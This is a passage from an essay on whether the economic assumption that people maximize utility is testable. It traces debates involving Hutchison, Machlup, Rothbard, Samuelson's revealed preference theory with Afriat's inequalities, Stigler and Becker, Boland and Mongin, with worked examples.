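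Hutchison was teaching in Baghdad when he learned of the attack, and he had no copy of his own book, so he wrote his reply, published in 1941, from a typescript. He began by quoting a footnote from Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), where Knight called himself a radical empiricist in logic, and offered it as a fair account of his own starting point. He then maintained his book's position that introspection can suggest a hypothesis about other people but cannot establish it, since it covers only one person. To go further, an economist must at least ask other people, and psychologists warn that people's accounts of themselves are often self-justifying.

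Hutchison also had a political reason to insist on observation. He had lived in Germany until 1938, among what he called champions of a persecuting mass creed, and he told Knight that a scientist could struggle against such people only by persistently appealing to tests against the facts. This is a good reason to want claims that people with different convictions can check together, but it does not show that a claim based on understanding has no content.

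Knight therefore answers the complaint that the postulates are true by definition, since a claim about what people actually want can be false. But he gives up the idea that a record of behaviour could refute the postulates. If two of a shopper's purchases conflict, the economist can look for a purpose that makes sense of both, and Knight supplies no rule for deciding between two observers who interpret them differently. Hutchison also weakens his own answer by allowing economists to ask people about their purposes, however cautiously. The evidence is then no longer limited to what a camera could record, and some claims about purposes become testable by his own standard. O'Brien notes that Hutchison was also willing to compare how much utility different people get, which is inconsistent because such comparisons start from introspection and no conceivable data could test them.

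### Machlup and indirect testing

The next major exchange took place in the *Southern Economic Journal*. In "The Problem of Verification in Economics" (1955), Fritz Machlup placed economists on a spectrum from "a priorists" to "ultra-empiricists". The a priorists, including Mises, Knight and Robbins, thought that experience could not overturn the basic postulates. The ultra-empiricists, of whom Hutchison was Machlup's chief example, refused to use any assumption that they could not test independently.

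Machlup argued that different parts of a theory call for different treatment. In his example about table salt, the fundamental assumption is that people act rationally and can rank their preferences consistently. A specific assumption, which anyone can check, is that salt takes up a small part of most household budgets. From these assumptions and a fall in the price of salt, the economist deduces that people will not increase their salt consumption in proportion. If the prediction is correct, the fundamental assumption has passed an indirect test and does not need a separate one.

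In his rejoinder of 1956 he stated the conditions for an indirect test more exactly. Let A be the untestable assumption, B the testable ones and C the prediction. Then

A and B together must imply C, but neither A alone nor B alone may imply C.

This is a useful condition, but utility maximization does not always meet it. If A is a tautology, anything that follows from A and B follows from B alone. With menu-indexed options, "people maximize utility" is true of every possible pattern of choice, so it cannot be tested indirectly, however many predictions come true. Machlup's defence works only for versions of the assumption that already rule out some patterns of choice.

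His salt prediction also requires an assumption he leaves out, that households have little use for extra salt. People with perfectly consistent rankings could buy three times as much after a small price cut if they wanted it to clear ice from their drives. The assumption of a consistent ranking adds that salt at the new price is the same good as before and that households rank it as they did before. A defender of the theory can withdraw these assumptions when a prediction fails.

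Machlup did not expect the fundamental assumption to be withdrawn in this way or overturned by observation. Following the philosopher Felix Kaufmann, he called such assumptions rules of procedure, which economists keep as long as they are useful and replace when other rules explain more. He added, following Alfred Schutz, that an assumption about motives should be understandable, in that we can imagine sensible people acting on it at least sometimes. He conceded that direct tests would show that the assumption of profit maximization does not always fit the facts, and that the deviations could sometimes be significant. He nevertheless thought economists should keep the assumption, because it gives fairly good results in many applications, and use good judgement about where to apply it.

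This concedes more to Hutchison than it seems to. A rule of procedure can't be true or false, so Machlup escapes the charge of tautology by no longer asserting that people maximize. His remaining factual claim is that economists who reason as if people maximize will usually predict well. That claim has content if the economists say in advance where they expect the rule to work, but if good judgement means leaving out the cases where it failed, the claim has no more content than a prediction with an unlimited *ceteris paribus* clause.

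Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, joined the debate in 1957 with *In Defense of "Extreme Apriorism"*. He agreed with Hutchison that economists should verify their assumptions and not only their conclusions, but he thought they could verify the assumptions by reflection, without statistics. He gave the example of a businessman who accepts lower profits to employ a good-for-nothing nephew. The businessman has not maximized money profit, but Rothbard said he has maximized "psychic profit", because he preferred employing his nephew to earning more money.

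Rothbard's example of the businessman shows how the theory can lose its content. The nephew's job refutes the claim that the businessman maximizes if the options are sums of money, but no decision could refute it if they include everything he might care about. Hutchison objected in 1956 that the broader claim reduces to saying that people maximize whatever they maximize. Rothbard replied that it was not a disguised definition, because it follows from the fact that people have ends and use means to pursue them. He may be right that this is a fact about human beings, but he also says that it is not even conceivably falsifiable. He therefore accepts the conclusion that mattered most to Hutchison and disputes only whether to call the claim a tautology.

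### Whether Machlup misrepresented Hutchison

Hutchison replied to Machlup in 1956 that he had never been an ultra-empiricist. The condition in his 1938 book allowed statements that economists could reduce by deduction to testable ones, which lets in assumptions that can be tested only indirectly. In "Rejoinder to a Reluctant Ultra-Empiricist", Machlup agreed that this passage ought to clear Hutchison of the charge, but he repeated the charge because he thought the rest of the reply showed Hutchison to be an ultra-empiricist after all.

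Caldwell partly sides with Machlup. He finds Hutchison's reply ambiguous, because Hutchison says that independent tests may not be required but also praises the history of utility theory for making its assumptions more testable. Hart (2009), in *Machlup's misrepresentation of Hutchison's methodology*, argues that Machlup never gave evidence for the label, and that it distracted from Hutchison's criticism of abstract deduction.

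Hart seems to be right on the main point. Wanting an assumption to be testable in principle is compatible with accepting it before anyone has tested it separately, so the ambiguity Caldwell finds is not a contradiction. Machlup also took Hutchison to be recommending that economists replace untestable assumptions with others based on statistics. Yet Hutchison considers such a plan in his 1938 book and rejects it, because economists had chosen the old assumptions for being easy to reason with, and there was no reason to expect realistic ones to lead to any interesting deductions. He wanted research on how people form expectations, and how far they plan, act from habit or learn from their mistakes. Machlup had some reason for his reading, since Hutchison did say that only extensive empirical investigation could finally settle such questions. But this is a view about how to find out what people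 do, and it is compatible with using an assumption in the meantime.

The argument over the label also left little room for Hutchison's 1956 question to Machlup about what the maximization principle was supposed to say. Hutchison thought that "consumers maximize utility" might mean only that people maximize no matter what they do. He preferred "consumers can arrange their preferences in an order", because it had testable implications. This wording is better, but it has those implications only if the economist also says what consumers are ordering. Hutchison cited the work on demand from Irving Fisher and Pareto to Samuelson, who had himself complained about circular explanations of choice. In Samuelson's theory, the consumer orders baskets of goods.

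## The view that fixing the goods makes the theory testable

Samuelson shared Hutchison's suspicion of circular explanations, but he thought economists could fix the problem without giving up pure theory. If the options are baskets of goods defined only by their quantities, then four packets of coffee are the same option no matter when or why a household buys them. Some combinations of purchases would then contradict the claim that a single ranking accounts for what a household buys. Samuelson, Ian Little, Hendrik Houthakker and Sydney Afriat worked out which ones.

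### Samuelson's complaint about circular explanations

In 1892 Irving Fisher tried to free economics from psychology by postulating that each individual acts as he desires. Wong (2006), in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, recalls Alan Sweezy's retort of 1934 that this means only that "each individual acts as he acts". Gustav Cassel went further, dropping utility and assuming only that people have demand functions, which give the quantities they buy at each set of prices. Samuelson later complained that Cassel never fully realized what he was assuming or denying about the world. A demand function that can take any shape fits any series of purchases at different prices, so removing the word "utility" does not by itself give a theory empirical content.

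John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen had the most advanced theory of demand in 1938. They had replaced quantities of utility with indifference curves, each of which joins baskets that a consumer likes equally. They assumed that the more tea a person has, the less coffee she will give up for another packet of tea. Samuelson asked why anyone should believe this, except that it leads to plausible demand functions. If we cannot learn how utility behaves by introspection, we cannot learn the slope of an indifference curve that way either. Economists argue in a circle if they assume the slope because it fits what people buy, and then use the slope to explain what people buy. He concluded that even this theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

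Samuelson was blunter in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). He wrote that economists explain market behaviour by preferences and define preferences by behaviour, and that they often conclude only that "people behave as they behave", which is consistent with anything anyone could do. But he thought utility theory could also yield "meaningful theorems", which are hypotheses about empirical data that someone could conceivably refute, if only under ideal conditions. Such a theorem may be false, unimportant or impractical to check. This standard is close to Hutchison's, but Samuelson thought utility theory met it, because maximizing behaviour restricts the prices and quantities an economist can observe.

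### The postulates of 1938

Samuelson began with three postulates about the consumer. At given prices and income, she buys one particular basket. If all prices and income change in the same proportion, she buys the same basket. And if she buys one basket when she could afford a second, she does not buy the second when she could afford the first. He soon pointed out that the third postulate implies the other two. Doubling all prices and income, for example, leaves the same baskets affordable, so a consumer who switched baskets would violate the third postulate.

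The remaining postulate is WARP, applied to purchases. Write p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p. If the consumer buys x at prices p and a different basket x′ at prices p′, then

if p·x′ ≤ p·x, then p′·x > p′·x′.

This yields a prediction without Hutchison's *ceteris paribus* clause. Suppose tea and coffee cost £1 a packet, and a household spends £10 on six packets of tea and four of coffee. Coffee then rises to £2, and the household's budget rises to £14, exactly enough for the old basket. If the household now buys four packets of tea and five of coffee, it violates WARP. It chose the old basket when the new one would have cost only £9, and has now chosen the new basket when it could still afford the old one.

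The same reasoning works for any number of goods. If the new budget is just enough for the old basket, then p′·x = p′·x′, and WARP requires p·x′ > p·x whenever the basket changes. Subtracting gives

(p′ − p)·(x′ − x) < 0.

If only the price of coffee has risen and the household has just enough money to buy its old basket, WARP implies that it must buy less coffee or leave the whole basket unchanged. An economist can't explain away a increase in coffee purchases by saying that the household became richer, because the prediction specifies the household's budget. The prediction is also weaker than the popular "law of demand". If the household still had only £10, it could buy five packets of coffee and no tea without violating WARP, because it could no longer afford the old basket.

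### From purchases to indifference curves

Little (1949), in *A reformulation of the theory of consumerʹs behaviour*, tried to base the theory of demand on consistent behaviour alone. He held that if behaviour is consistent, we must be able to explain it without referring to anything but the behaviour itself. But whether behaviour is consistent depends on how we describe it. The household that bought five packets of coffee behaved inconsistently only if coffee at £2 is the same good as coffee at £1, and we cannot tell from the purchases whether it is.

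Little had also shown how to recover an indifference curve for two goods from enough well-chosen purchases. Samuelson credited him with this result in 1948 and published another proof. Suppose a woman buys four packets of tea and four of coffee when their prices are equal. She could have bought five of tea and three of coffee for the same money, so that basket ranks lower. The researcher then varies the prices until she buys five and three, say when coffee costs five-thirds as much as tea. At those prices, six of tea and 2.4 of coffee would have cost the same, so that basket ranks lower still.

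The researcher can also approach the curve from above, by finding baskets that the consumer buys when a basket already on the list would have cost the same. If she always spends half her money on each good, this shows that six packets of tea and about 2.86 of coffee rank above four of each. For her to like a basket with six packets of tea as much as four of each, it must therefore contain between 2.4 and 2.86 packets of coffee. Moving half a packet of tea at a time narrows the range to between 2.55 and 2.77, and smaller steps bring it closer to the exact answer, 2⅔.

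Every step uses a different purchase, so the method works only if her tastes stay the same throughout the experiment. It also assumes that the comparisons never run in a circle. With two goods, WARP is enough to guarantee this. With three or more it is not, as the following purchases of a single fruit show:

| Day | Melon | Pineapple | Mango | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | £3 | Melon |
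| Tuesday | £3 | £2 | £1 | Pineapple |
| Wednesday | £1 | £3 | £2 | Mango |

On Monday the shopper bought the melon but could have afforded the pineapple. On Tuesday the shopper bought the pineapple but could have afforded the mango, and on Wednesday bought the mango but could have afforded the melon. WARP holds, because no two of the fruits were both within the budget on more than one day. Yet the melon ranks above the pineapple, the pineapple above the mango and the mango above the melon.

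Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with SARP, which forbids circles of any length. Hands (2007) explains in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* that SARP added the one restriction ordinal utility theory places on demand that the 1938 theory lacked, the symmetry of substitution effects. Symmetry means that, if a household is compensated for small price changes, raising the price of tea by a penny changes its purchases of coffee by as much as raising the price of coffee by a penny changes its purchases of tea. Economists need this condition to infer that some utility function lies behind the demand. Samuelson had not minded its absence in 1938, because he wanted to do without utility. After Houthakker's proof, he announced that the programme was complete, since revealed-preference theory now had all the empirical implications of ordinal utility theory.

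### Whether the programme changed its aim

In a book first published in 1978, Wong argues that Samuelson had three incompatible aims. In 1938 Samuelson wanted to derive the results of utility theory using only concepts that correspond to something observable. By 1948 he wanted to construct a person's indifference curves from their purchases, which makes sense only if the person has preferences to find. In 1950 he wanted the full observable equivalent of ordinal utility theory. Wong questions why Samuelson would look for a theory equivalent to utility theory if utility was objectionable, and what purpose the new theory served if it was not.

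The vocabulary supports Wong's account. Hands points out in *On Operationalisms and Economics* (2004) that the phrase "revealed preference" does not occur in the 1938 article, where Samuelson set out to eliminate preferences. He designed the theory to remove utility from economics, but it ended up making utility respectable.

Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, defends Samuelson against the charge that he changed his mind. Moscati reviews Samuelson's work at Harvard between 1936 and 1940 and finds that Samuelson tried out conflicting approaches in 1936 and 1937 but favoured ordinal utility from about mid-1938. On this reading, the young Samuelson was never a committed behaviourist, and his articles of 1948 and 1950 continue a position he had held for a decade. This answers the biographical question well, but the article of early 1938 still conflicts with the later ones.

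Wong's further objection does not depend on what Samuelson believed. He asks how two theories can be logically equivalent when one is observable and the other is not. They are equivalent in the purchases they permit. One mentions a ranking and the other only purchases, but any series of purchases that refutes one also refutes the other. Samuelson concluded much the same in 1953, when he said that only convenience could decide between the two formulations. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) likewise treated a maximum principle as an economical way of describing what we observe.

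This equivalence helps against the tautology charge, but it undermines the reason Samuelson gave in 1938 for the new theory. If ordinal utility theory forbids the same purchases as SARP, it was already testable when applied to bundles of goods, and economists did not need to remove utility from it. Akhabbar (2013), in *Samuelson and the Non-Substitution Theorem*, says that Samuelson considered revealed-preference theory operational because it rests on the bundles of goods that people consume. Those bundles make both theories testable. If the theorist describes every purchase as a different option, WARP and SARP forbid nothing, even though neither mentions utility.

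Wong rejects the suggestion that Arrow, Richter and Afriat solved Samuelson's problems, because he thinks the problems themselves are flawed. He may be right about the attempt to explain choice without preferences, but researchers can still use Afriat's work to check whether a household's purchases fit any ranking of baskets. Hands observes in *The Road to Rationalization* that economists repeatedly revised consumer theory to improve its empirical foundations but never agreed on its empirical content.

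### GARP and Afriat's inequalities

Houthakker's proof concerns a whole demand function, which says what the consumer would buy at every possible set of prices. Afriat started from what a researcher can actually have, a finite list of purchases. Suppose the consumer buys basket xᵢ at prices pᵢ, for i = 1, 2, …, n. Write xᵢ R⁰ xⱼ if pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ, so that xⱼ was affordable when the consumer bought xᵢ. Write xᵢ R xⱼ if a chain of such steps leads from xᵢ to xⱼ. GARP requires that

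if xᵢ R xⱼ, then pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ.

GARP requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, then xᵢ was not strictly cheaper than xⱼ when the consumer bought xⱼ. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, note that GARP allows indifference curves with flat parts, whereas SARP does not. For example, a consumer who cares only about the total number of packets can, without violating GARP, buy different baskets on two occasions when both baskets cost the same.

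Afriat's theorem links GARP to a set of inequalities. The purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there are numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for every i and j,

Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ(pⱼ·xᵢ − pⱼ·xⱼ).

We can read Uᵢ as the utility of basket xᵢ, and λⱼ as the utility of an extra pound when the consumer bought xⱼ. The inequality then means that the utility of xᵢ can exceed that of xⱼ by at most λⱼ times the extra cost of xᵢ. If xᵢ was cheaper, its utility must be lower by at least λⱼ times the saving.

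Any numbers that satisfy the inequalities give a utility function:

u(x) = the smallest of Uⱼ + λⱼ(pⱼ·x − pⱼ·xⱼ) over all purchases j.

This function rationalizes the purchases. If the consumer could have afforded basket x when she bought xⱼ, the term for purchase j is at most Uⱼ, so u(x) is at most Uⱼ. The inequalities imply that u(xⱼ) equals Uⱼ, so no basket she could have afforded had higher utility than the one she bought.

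The household that drinks tea and coffee can illustrate both outcomes. In week 1 both goods cost £1, and it buys six packets of tea and four of coffee. In week 2 coffee costs £2 and the household spends £14. Consider two baskets it might buy:

| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tea, 4 coffee (bought in week 1) | £10 | £14 |
| 8 tea, 3 coffee (passes if bought in week 2) | £11 | £14 |
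| 4 tea, 5 coffee (fails if bought in week 2) | £9 | £14 |

Suppose the household buys eight packets of tea and three of coffee in week 2. It could still have afforded the old basket, so the new one ranks at least as high. It could not have afforded the new basket in week 1, so nothing points the other way. Afriat's inequalities are

U₂ ≤ U₁ + λ₁(11 − 10) and U₁ ≤ U₂ + λ₂(14 − 14).

The values U₁ = 10, U₂ = 11 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy both. With t packets of tea and c of coffee, they give the utility function

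u = the smaller of t + c and t + 2c − 3.

In week 1 the household could afford baskets with t + c up to 10, so utility could not exceed 10, and the basket it bought reached 10. In week 2 it could afford baskets with t + 2c up to 14. Utility could not exceed 11, and the basket it bought reached 11.

Now suppose the household buys four packets of tea and five of coffee in week 2. The inequalities become

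U₂ ≤ U₁ + λ₁(9 − 10) and U₁ ≤ U₂ + λ₂(14 − 14).

The first makes U₂ smaller than U₁ because λ₁ is positive, but the second makes U₂ at least as large as U₁. No numbers satisfy both, so no utility function that always values more goods can rationalize these purchases.

With hundreds of purchases, a computer can search for suitable numbers by linear programming or check directly for chains that violate GARP. The same restrictions produce forecasts. After week 1, the theory predicts that the household will buy no more than four packets of coffee if it spends £14 in week 2, but not whether it will buy zero, three or four.

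Blundell (2017), in *Consumer Behaviour & Revealed Preference*, lists this imprecision as one of two main criticisms of the empirical method, although he thinks recent techniques have answered both. Crawford and De Rock explain that each additional purchase can narrow the range. Statistical estimates of how spending on each good varies with income can also narrow it. The other criticism Blundell lists is that a failed test doesn't show what kind of irrationality or change in tastes caused the failure. That is harder to answer, because a failed test may not show irrationality or a change in tastes at all.

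### What the test takes for granted

Crawford and De Rock present the method as a way to learn from observable facts with as few untestable assumptions as possible. It does assume little compared with statistical models of demand. For example, it doesn't specify a formula for the utility function or a distribution for random errors. But they define purchases as rationalizable if there is one function u such that, in every period, the basket bought maximizes u(x) among the baskets that cost no more. This function doesn't change over time, depends only on quantities, and increases with every good. Each of these features restricts what can count as a different option or a different preference, and dropping any of them can make the purchases of the household that bought five packets of coffee rationalizable.

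**The same name and quantity mean the same good.** *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* notes that people have preferences about elections and hurricanes as well as purchases, but that consumer theory limits the objects of choice to bundles of commodities and services. The theory then relies on the market's categories to sort these goods. If the shop switched to a better roast between the two weeks but kept the label, five packets in week 2 were not the same option as five packets in week 1, and the household may have been consistent. A researcher who knows about the new roast should record the two roasts as different goods.

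A single choice does not support the assumption that tastes stay the same between purchases. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Rothbard infers from an hour spent at a concert instead of a movie that the person ranked the concert higher. That ranking holds only for the moment of choice, and the person may rank the movie higher tomorrow. Samuelson needs the ranking to last, and in 1948 he acknowledged that behaviour reveals a pattern only "if there is such a consistent pattern".

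**More is better.** As with the apples and pears, unspent money is evidence of a strict preference only if the household wanted more of something. Otherwise it may have liked the two baskets equally, in which case its purchases do not conflict.

**Prices do not affect how much people like the goods.** Some people enjoy a watch more because it was expensive, and some take a high price as a sign of quality. If we allow utility to depend on prices in any way at all, we can write

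u(x, p) = p·x,

so that a basket is worth exactly what it costs. Every household that spends its whole budget then maximizes utility, whatever it buys. This function increases with every good and never changes over time, so the assumptions about tastes and about more being better do nothing to restore the theory's content. A budget is a kind of menu, and letting its prices enter the utility function is another way of including the menu in the description of the option.

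Researchers often have records of a household's groceries but not of its other purchases. To test the groceries alone, they have to assume separability, which means that the ranking of grocery baskets does not depend on the other purchases. A household that bought a coffee machine between the two weeks would break this assumption, even if it had a single, stable ranking of everything it owned and consumed.

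Samuelson's approach therefore tests a combination of claims. A violation of GARP means that at least one of them is false, but the household may still have maximized. The researcher can adopt the market's categories before seeing any purchases, which stops a defender from redrawing them to fit the purchases. That is a good reason to use them in a test, but they may not match the distinctions the household cares about.

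Some of the excuses are easier to check than others. The shop's records would show whether it changed its coffee, and a receipt would show whether the household bought a machine. A change in taste may leave no trace except the purchase it is supposed to explain. An economist who accepts that excuse without other evidence is again saying only that people behave as they behave.

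## The view that maximization cannot be tested and need not be

Some economists agree that no behaviour could refute the claim that people maximize, but see no reason to give it up. Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard thought we can know it is true without observing any behaviour. George Stigler and Gary Becker used it as a rule about where to look for explanations. Lawrence Boland argued that it may be false but that nobody could show this.

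### Mises and Rothbard on action

In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Rothbard replies to Sweezy's jibe that Fisher's postulate means only "each individual acts as he acts". Like Mises, he defines action as purposeful, unlike the movements of stones and planets, so we can infer people's wants from what they do. He thinks economists therefore know their basic laws but face facts too tangled to test them, whereas physicists can isolate facts in a laboratory but have to guess at the laws.

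The claim that people have purposes has content, but it does not restrict what they choose. Rothbard derives the law of diminishing marginal utility from this claim, without any psychological theory of how wants become satisfied. People put each unit of a good to the most valuable use that remains, so each extra unit serves a less valuable use. Suppose a woman with one bucket of water waters her roses, and with a second bucket also washes her car. By this reasoning, watering the roses was worth more to her. If she had washed the car first, that would have been worth more. The law fits either order, because the order is the only evidence of what the uses are worth to her.

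Mises distinguished consistency from constancy. A person is consistent if, at one moment, they rank A above B, B above C, and A above C, and constant if they keep the same ranking over time. Rothbard sees nothing irrational in a ranking that changes, and he accuses revealed-preference theorists of assuming constancy while calling it consistency. He is right that their tests need constancy. The shopper whose purchases of a melon, a pineapple and a mango formed a cycle made them on three different days, so the shopper's ranking could have changed between purchases.

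But Rothbard's distinction leaves no way to observe inconsistency. Choices that form a circle happen at different moments, and the ranking may have changed between them. In effect, he treats the same option at two moments as two different options. He also rejects questionnaires, since people may lie, and may value things differently when they talk about them than when they choose.

Rothbard quotes the economist Charles Kennedy, who admitted that no respectable science would accept the assumption of constancy but kept it because utility theory would otherwise be useless. Rothbard calls this abandoning truth for a "spurious usefulness". Stigler and Becker based their case entirely on usefulness.

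### Stable tastes as a working rule

The title of Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) means that there is no arguing about tastes. People usually take this to mean that a discussion is over once it reaches a difference in tastes. Stigler and Becker propose instead that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, do not change from year to year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, an economist who assumes stable tastes has to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, instead of giving up on an explanation and saying that tastes changed. Stigler and Becker say that their assumption is about the world and cannot be proved directly, and that economists should choose between the two approaches according to which gives more useful results.

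They use "price" in a broad sense. In their theory, households combine the goods they buy with time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. One such commodity is music appreciation, M, which depends on the time t someone spends on music and on their skill S:

M = M(t, S).

Skill grows with past listening and education. The cost of one more unit of appreciation is

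w/m − A,

where w is the value of an hour, m is the appreciation that an extra hour produces, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save later by building skill. Suppose an hour is worth £20 and ignore A. A beginner who gets two units of appreciation from an hour pays £10 a unit, while a practised listener who gets five pays £4. People may therefore want more music as they hear more of it because appreciation has become cheaper, even if their tastes are the same as before.

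The effect is reversed for heroin, because past use makes euphoria harder to produce. Suppose a user takes ten doses a week and gets ten units of euphoria from each. If a dose later yields only five units, euphoria costs twice as much. A user who cuts back from 100 units a week to 70 now needs 14 doses, so heroin use rises even though euphoria falls. A user who cuts back to 40 units needs only eight doses. Heroin use therefore grows only if the demand for euphoria is fairly insensitive to its price. Stigler and Becker conclude that this insensitivity causes the addiction, rather than the addiction causing the insensitivity. They also predict that demand will be sensitive to price for beneficial addictions, such as music, and insensitive for harmful ones. An economist who says only that tastes changed has no reason to expect this difference.

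Stigler and Becker redescribe the options, since an hour at a concert now counts for more if the listener has been to many concerts before. Nobody can observe appreciation, euphoria or skill directly, and an economist who could assign any level of skill at any date could fit almost any purchases, just as if tastes could change freely. The redescription has empirical content because Stigler and Becker specify how skill changes, tying it to experience and education. They also give everyone the same tastes, so two people with the same opportunities and history should listen to the same amount of music. Boland (2013), in *The Foundations of Economic Method*, cites them as an example of an approach that makes all individuals "in effect, identical". Stigler and Becker do not claim to have explained every difference, and say they would welcome an account of why some people become addicted to alcohol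 and others to Mozart.

Their treatment of fashion is closer to a tautology. They say that people buy fashionable goods to produce "style", and admit that this sounds somewhat circular, since people seem to choose new things because they are new. But they draw consequences that could be false, such as that fashions will be stronger in clothes than in car pistons, which nobody sees, and that rich countries will pay more attention to fashion than poor ones. Without such consequences, "style" would be another name for a taste for new things.

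The rule is most useful when it leads economists to look for evidence beyond the purchases. Adams, Blundell and colleagues described the decline of smoking among educated British cohorts as a change in tastes. A follower of Stigler and Becker could say that these people always valued their health and had learned what tobacco does to it. Both accounts may fit the same purchases, but the second gives a researcher a reason to find out what smokers knew and when. Stigler and Becker call their hypothesis trivial, because it only requires economists to apply their usual logic as widely as possible, and also demanding, because it rules out an easy excuse. The rule can prove unproductive, but no observation can refute it, because a follower can always say that the right price has not yet been found.

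### Boland's "all-and-some" argument

Boland published "On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis" in 1981. Herbert Simon had argued that people settle for options that are good enough, and Harvey Leibenstein had argued that they often fail to maximize. In *Principles of economics*, Boland (2013) restates his reply that these critics may be right but cannot prove it.

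As with the white raven, observation can prove a claim that something exists but cannot refute it. A claim about everything, such as "all ravens are black", is the other way round, because one white raven refutes it and the next raven may always be white. Boland thinks economists assume something that combines the two forms:

for every decision-maker, there is something that he or she maximizes.

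The philosopher John Watkins had called such statements "all-and-some" in the 1950s and argued that, when the things they cover are unlimited in number, observation can neither prove nor refute them. We cannot prove that every decision-maker maximizes something, because we cannot check every decision-maker. To refute it, we would have to show that someone maximizes nothing. Suppose a man rents the first acceptable flat he sees. A critic may show that he did not get the lowest rent, the most space or the shortest journey to work, but a defender can always suggest something else he might be maximizing, because there are infinitely many possibilities.

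Boland denies that this makes the statement a tautology. Nobody can conceive of a counterexample to "I am here or I am not here", but we can conceive of a person who maximizes nothing. He calls the statement metaphysical, meaning that economists have put it beyond question for the purposes of their research. When a model fails, they look for another model in which people maximize. Boland says many readers wrongly took him to be defending the truth of the assumption. He advises critics to build a model without the assumption and see which model fits the data better.

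Whether Boland is right that the statement could be false depends on what "maximizes" means. If it means only that some function has its highest value at the chosen option, the statement is true of everyone who chooses anything, as in the menu-indexing proof, and a person who maximizes nothing is inconceivable. If it means that people get the most of something they really want, such as satisfaction, the statement could be false, because someone who chooses between two meals by tossing a coin may get the one they would enjoy less. Boland needs this second meaning, although he does not require people to calculate what is best.

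In *The Methodology of Economic Model Building*, Boland gives another reason why a theory can survive a failed test. Economists usually test a theory by building a model, which adds simplifying assumptions. If the theory is that people spend more when their income rises, the model might assume that spending follows a straight line. If the data do not fit the line, an economist can try a curve and keep the theory. Boland concludes that refuting the theory would require refuting every possible model of it, which is impossible because there are infinitely many.

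But a single comparison can refute infinitely many models at once. If a household's income rises and its spending falls while nothing else relevant changes, no function in which spending increases with income fits, whether linear or curved. Philippe Mongin used the same kind of reasoning against Boland's main argument.

### Mongin's cycle of three choices

Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, uses utility theory itself as a counterexample to Watkins. He restates Boland's claim as follows:

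for every consumer, there is a continuous function V that represents his or her preferences.

This is an all-and-some statement about unlimited numbers of consumers and functions. It is also equivalent to the axioms that the consumer's preferences are complete, reflexive, transitive and continuous. No finite set of observations can refute continuity, but one preference cycle refutes transitivity. Two equivalent statements must be open to the same refutations, so Mongin concludes that observation can refute the statement about V too.

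He also derives the contradiction directly. Let α, β and γ be three bundles of goods. Suppose a consumer strictly prefers α to β, regards β as at least as good as γ, and regards γ as at least as good as α. A function that represented these preferences would have to satisfy

V(α) > V(β), V(β) ≥ V(γ) and V(γ) ≥ V(α).

Together these imply that V(α) is greater than itself, so no such function exists, and there is no need to check the possible functions one at a time.

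Mongin takes one explanation from Herbert Simon, who distinguished claims that an observable thing exists from claims that a theoretical quantity exists. "There is a unicorn" is a claim of the first kind, and we learn nothing about one forest by searching another. "There is a number k such that y = kx in every observation" is a claim of the second kind. If x = 1 and y = 2 in one observation, k must be 2, and if x = 2 and y = 6 in another, k must be 3. No number fits both, so two observations are enough to refute the claim. The claim that a utility function exists is closer to the second kind.

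Mongin shows, by reversing the order of the words, that Simon's distinction does not guarantee that a claim about a theoretical quantity is refutable. "For every observation, there is a number k such that y = kx" permits k to be 2 the first time and 3 the second, so it fits any data in which x is never zero. Menu-indexing makes the same change to utility theory by replacing the refutable claim "there is one ranking that accounts for the choice from every menu" with the irrefutable claim "for every menu, there is a ranking that accounts for the choice."

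Mongin's other explanation is that "there is a function" belongs to second-order logic, which makes claims about the existence of functions and properties as well as of individual things. In his examples, we can drop "there is a function" and simply give the function a name. If U(c, x) is the utility of bundle x to consumer c, the statement becomes

for every consumer c and all bundles x and y, U(c, x) ≥ U(c, y) exactly when c regards x as at least as good as y.

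A theorem Herbert Bohnert proved in 1967 ensures that this kind of translation does not change what follows about the consumer's preferences. The translated claim is an ordinary one about all consumers and bundles, so a counterexample can refute it. Mongin suggests that the usual view about existence claims may still be right for claims about individual things.

Dasgupta and colleagues give a counterexample that does not need second-order logic. It is the claim that everyone brought up outside a clinic breathed in, during their first year, some pollutant that makes all who breathe it as infants completely bald by 25. This is also an all-and-some statement, but a 30-year-old with hair who was brought up outside a clinic refutes it, without any test of the pollutants. The words "there is" therefore do not by themselves make a statement irrefutable.

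### Recognizing the same bundle

Boland replied to Mongin in a note to *Principles of economics* that "everyone maximizes something" is incomplete and may become refutable if we add, for example, that the thing maximized is transitive. He and Mongin can therefore agree that observation could refute the statement about V. They disagree about whether economists are making this statement when they say that people maximize.

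Mongin has a good answer on transitivity. He says that maximizing has no meaning when preferences run in a circle, and any function that gives each bundle a number ranks the bundles transitively anyway. But his falsifier needs another assumption, which is that α is the same bundle in the first choice and the third. He assumes this when he refers to "given observable bundles". Suppose we number each bundle by the choice in which it appears. The inequalities become

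V(α₁) > V(β₁), V(β₂) ≥ V(γ₂) and V(γ₃) ≥ V(α₃).

These inequalities are consistent, since we can assign utility 1 to the bundle on the left of each and 0 to the one on the right. Mongin's argument succeeds if the observer may treat α₁ and α₃ as one option, and Boland's claim that people maximize "something" is irrefutable if a defender may always treat them as two. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the domain, and the logical form of the maximization claim does not settle it.

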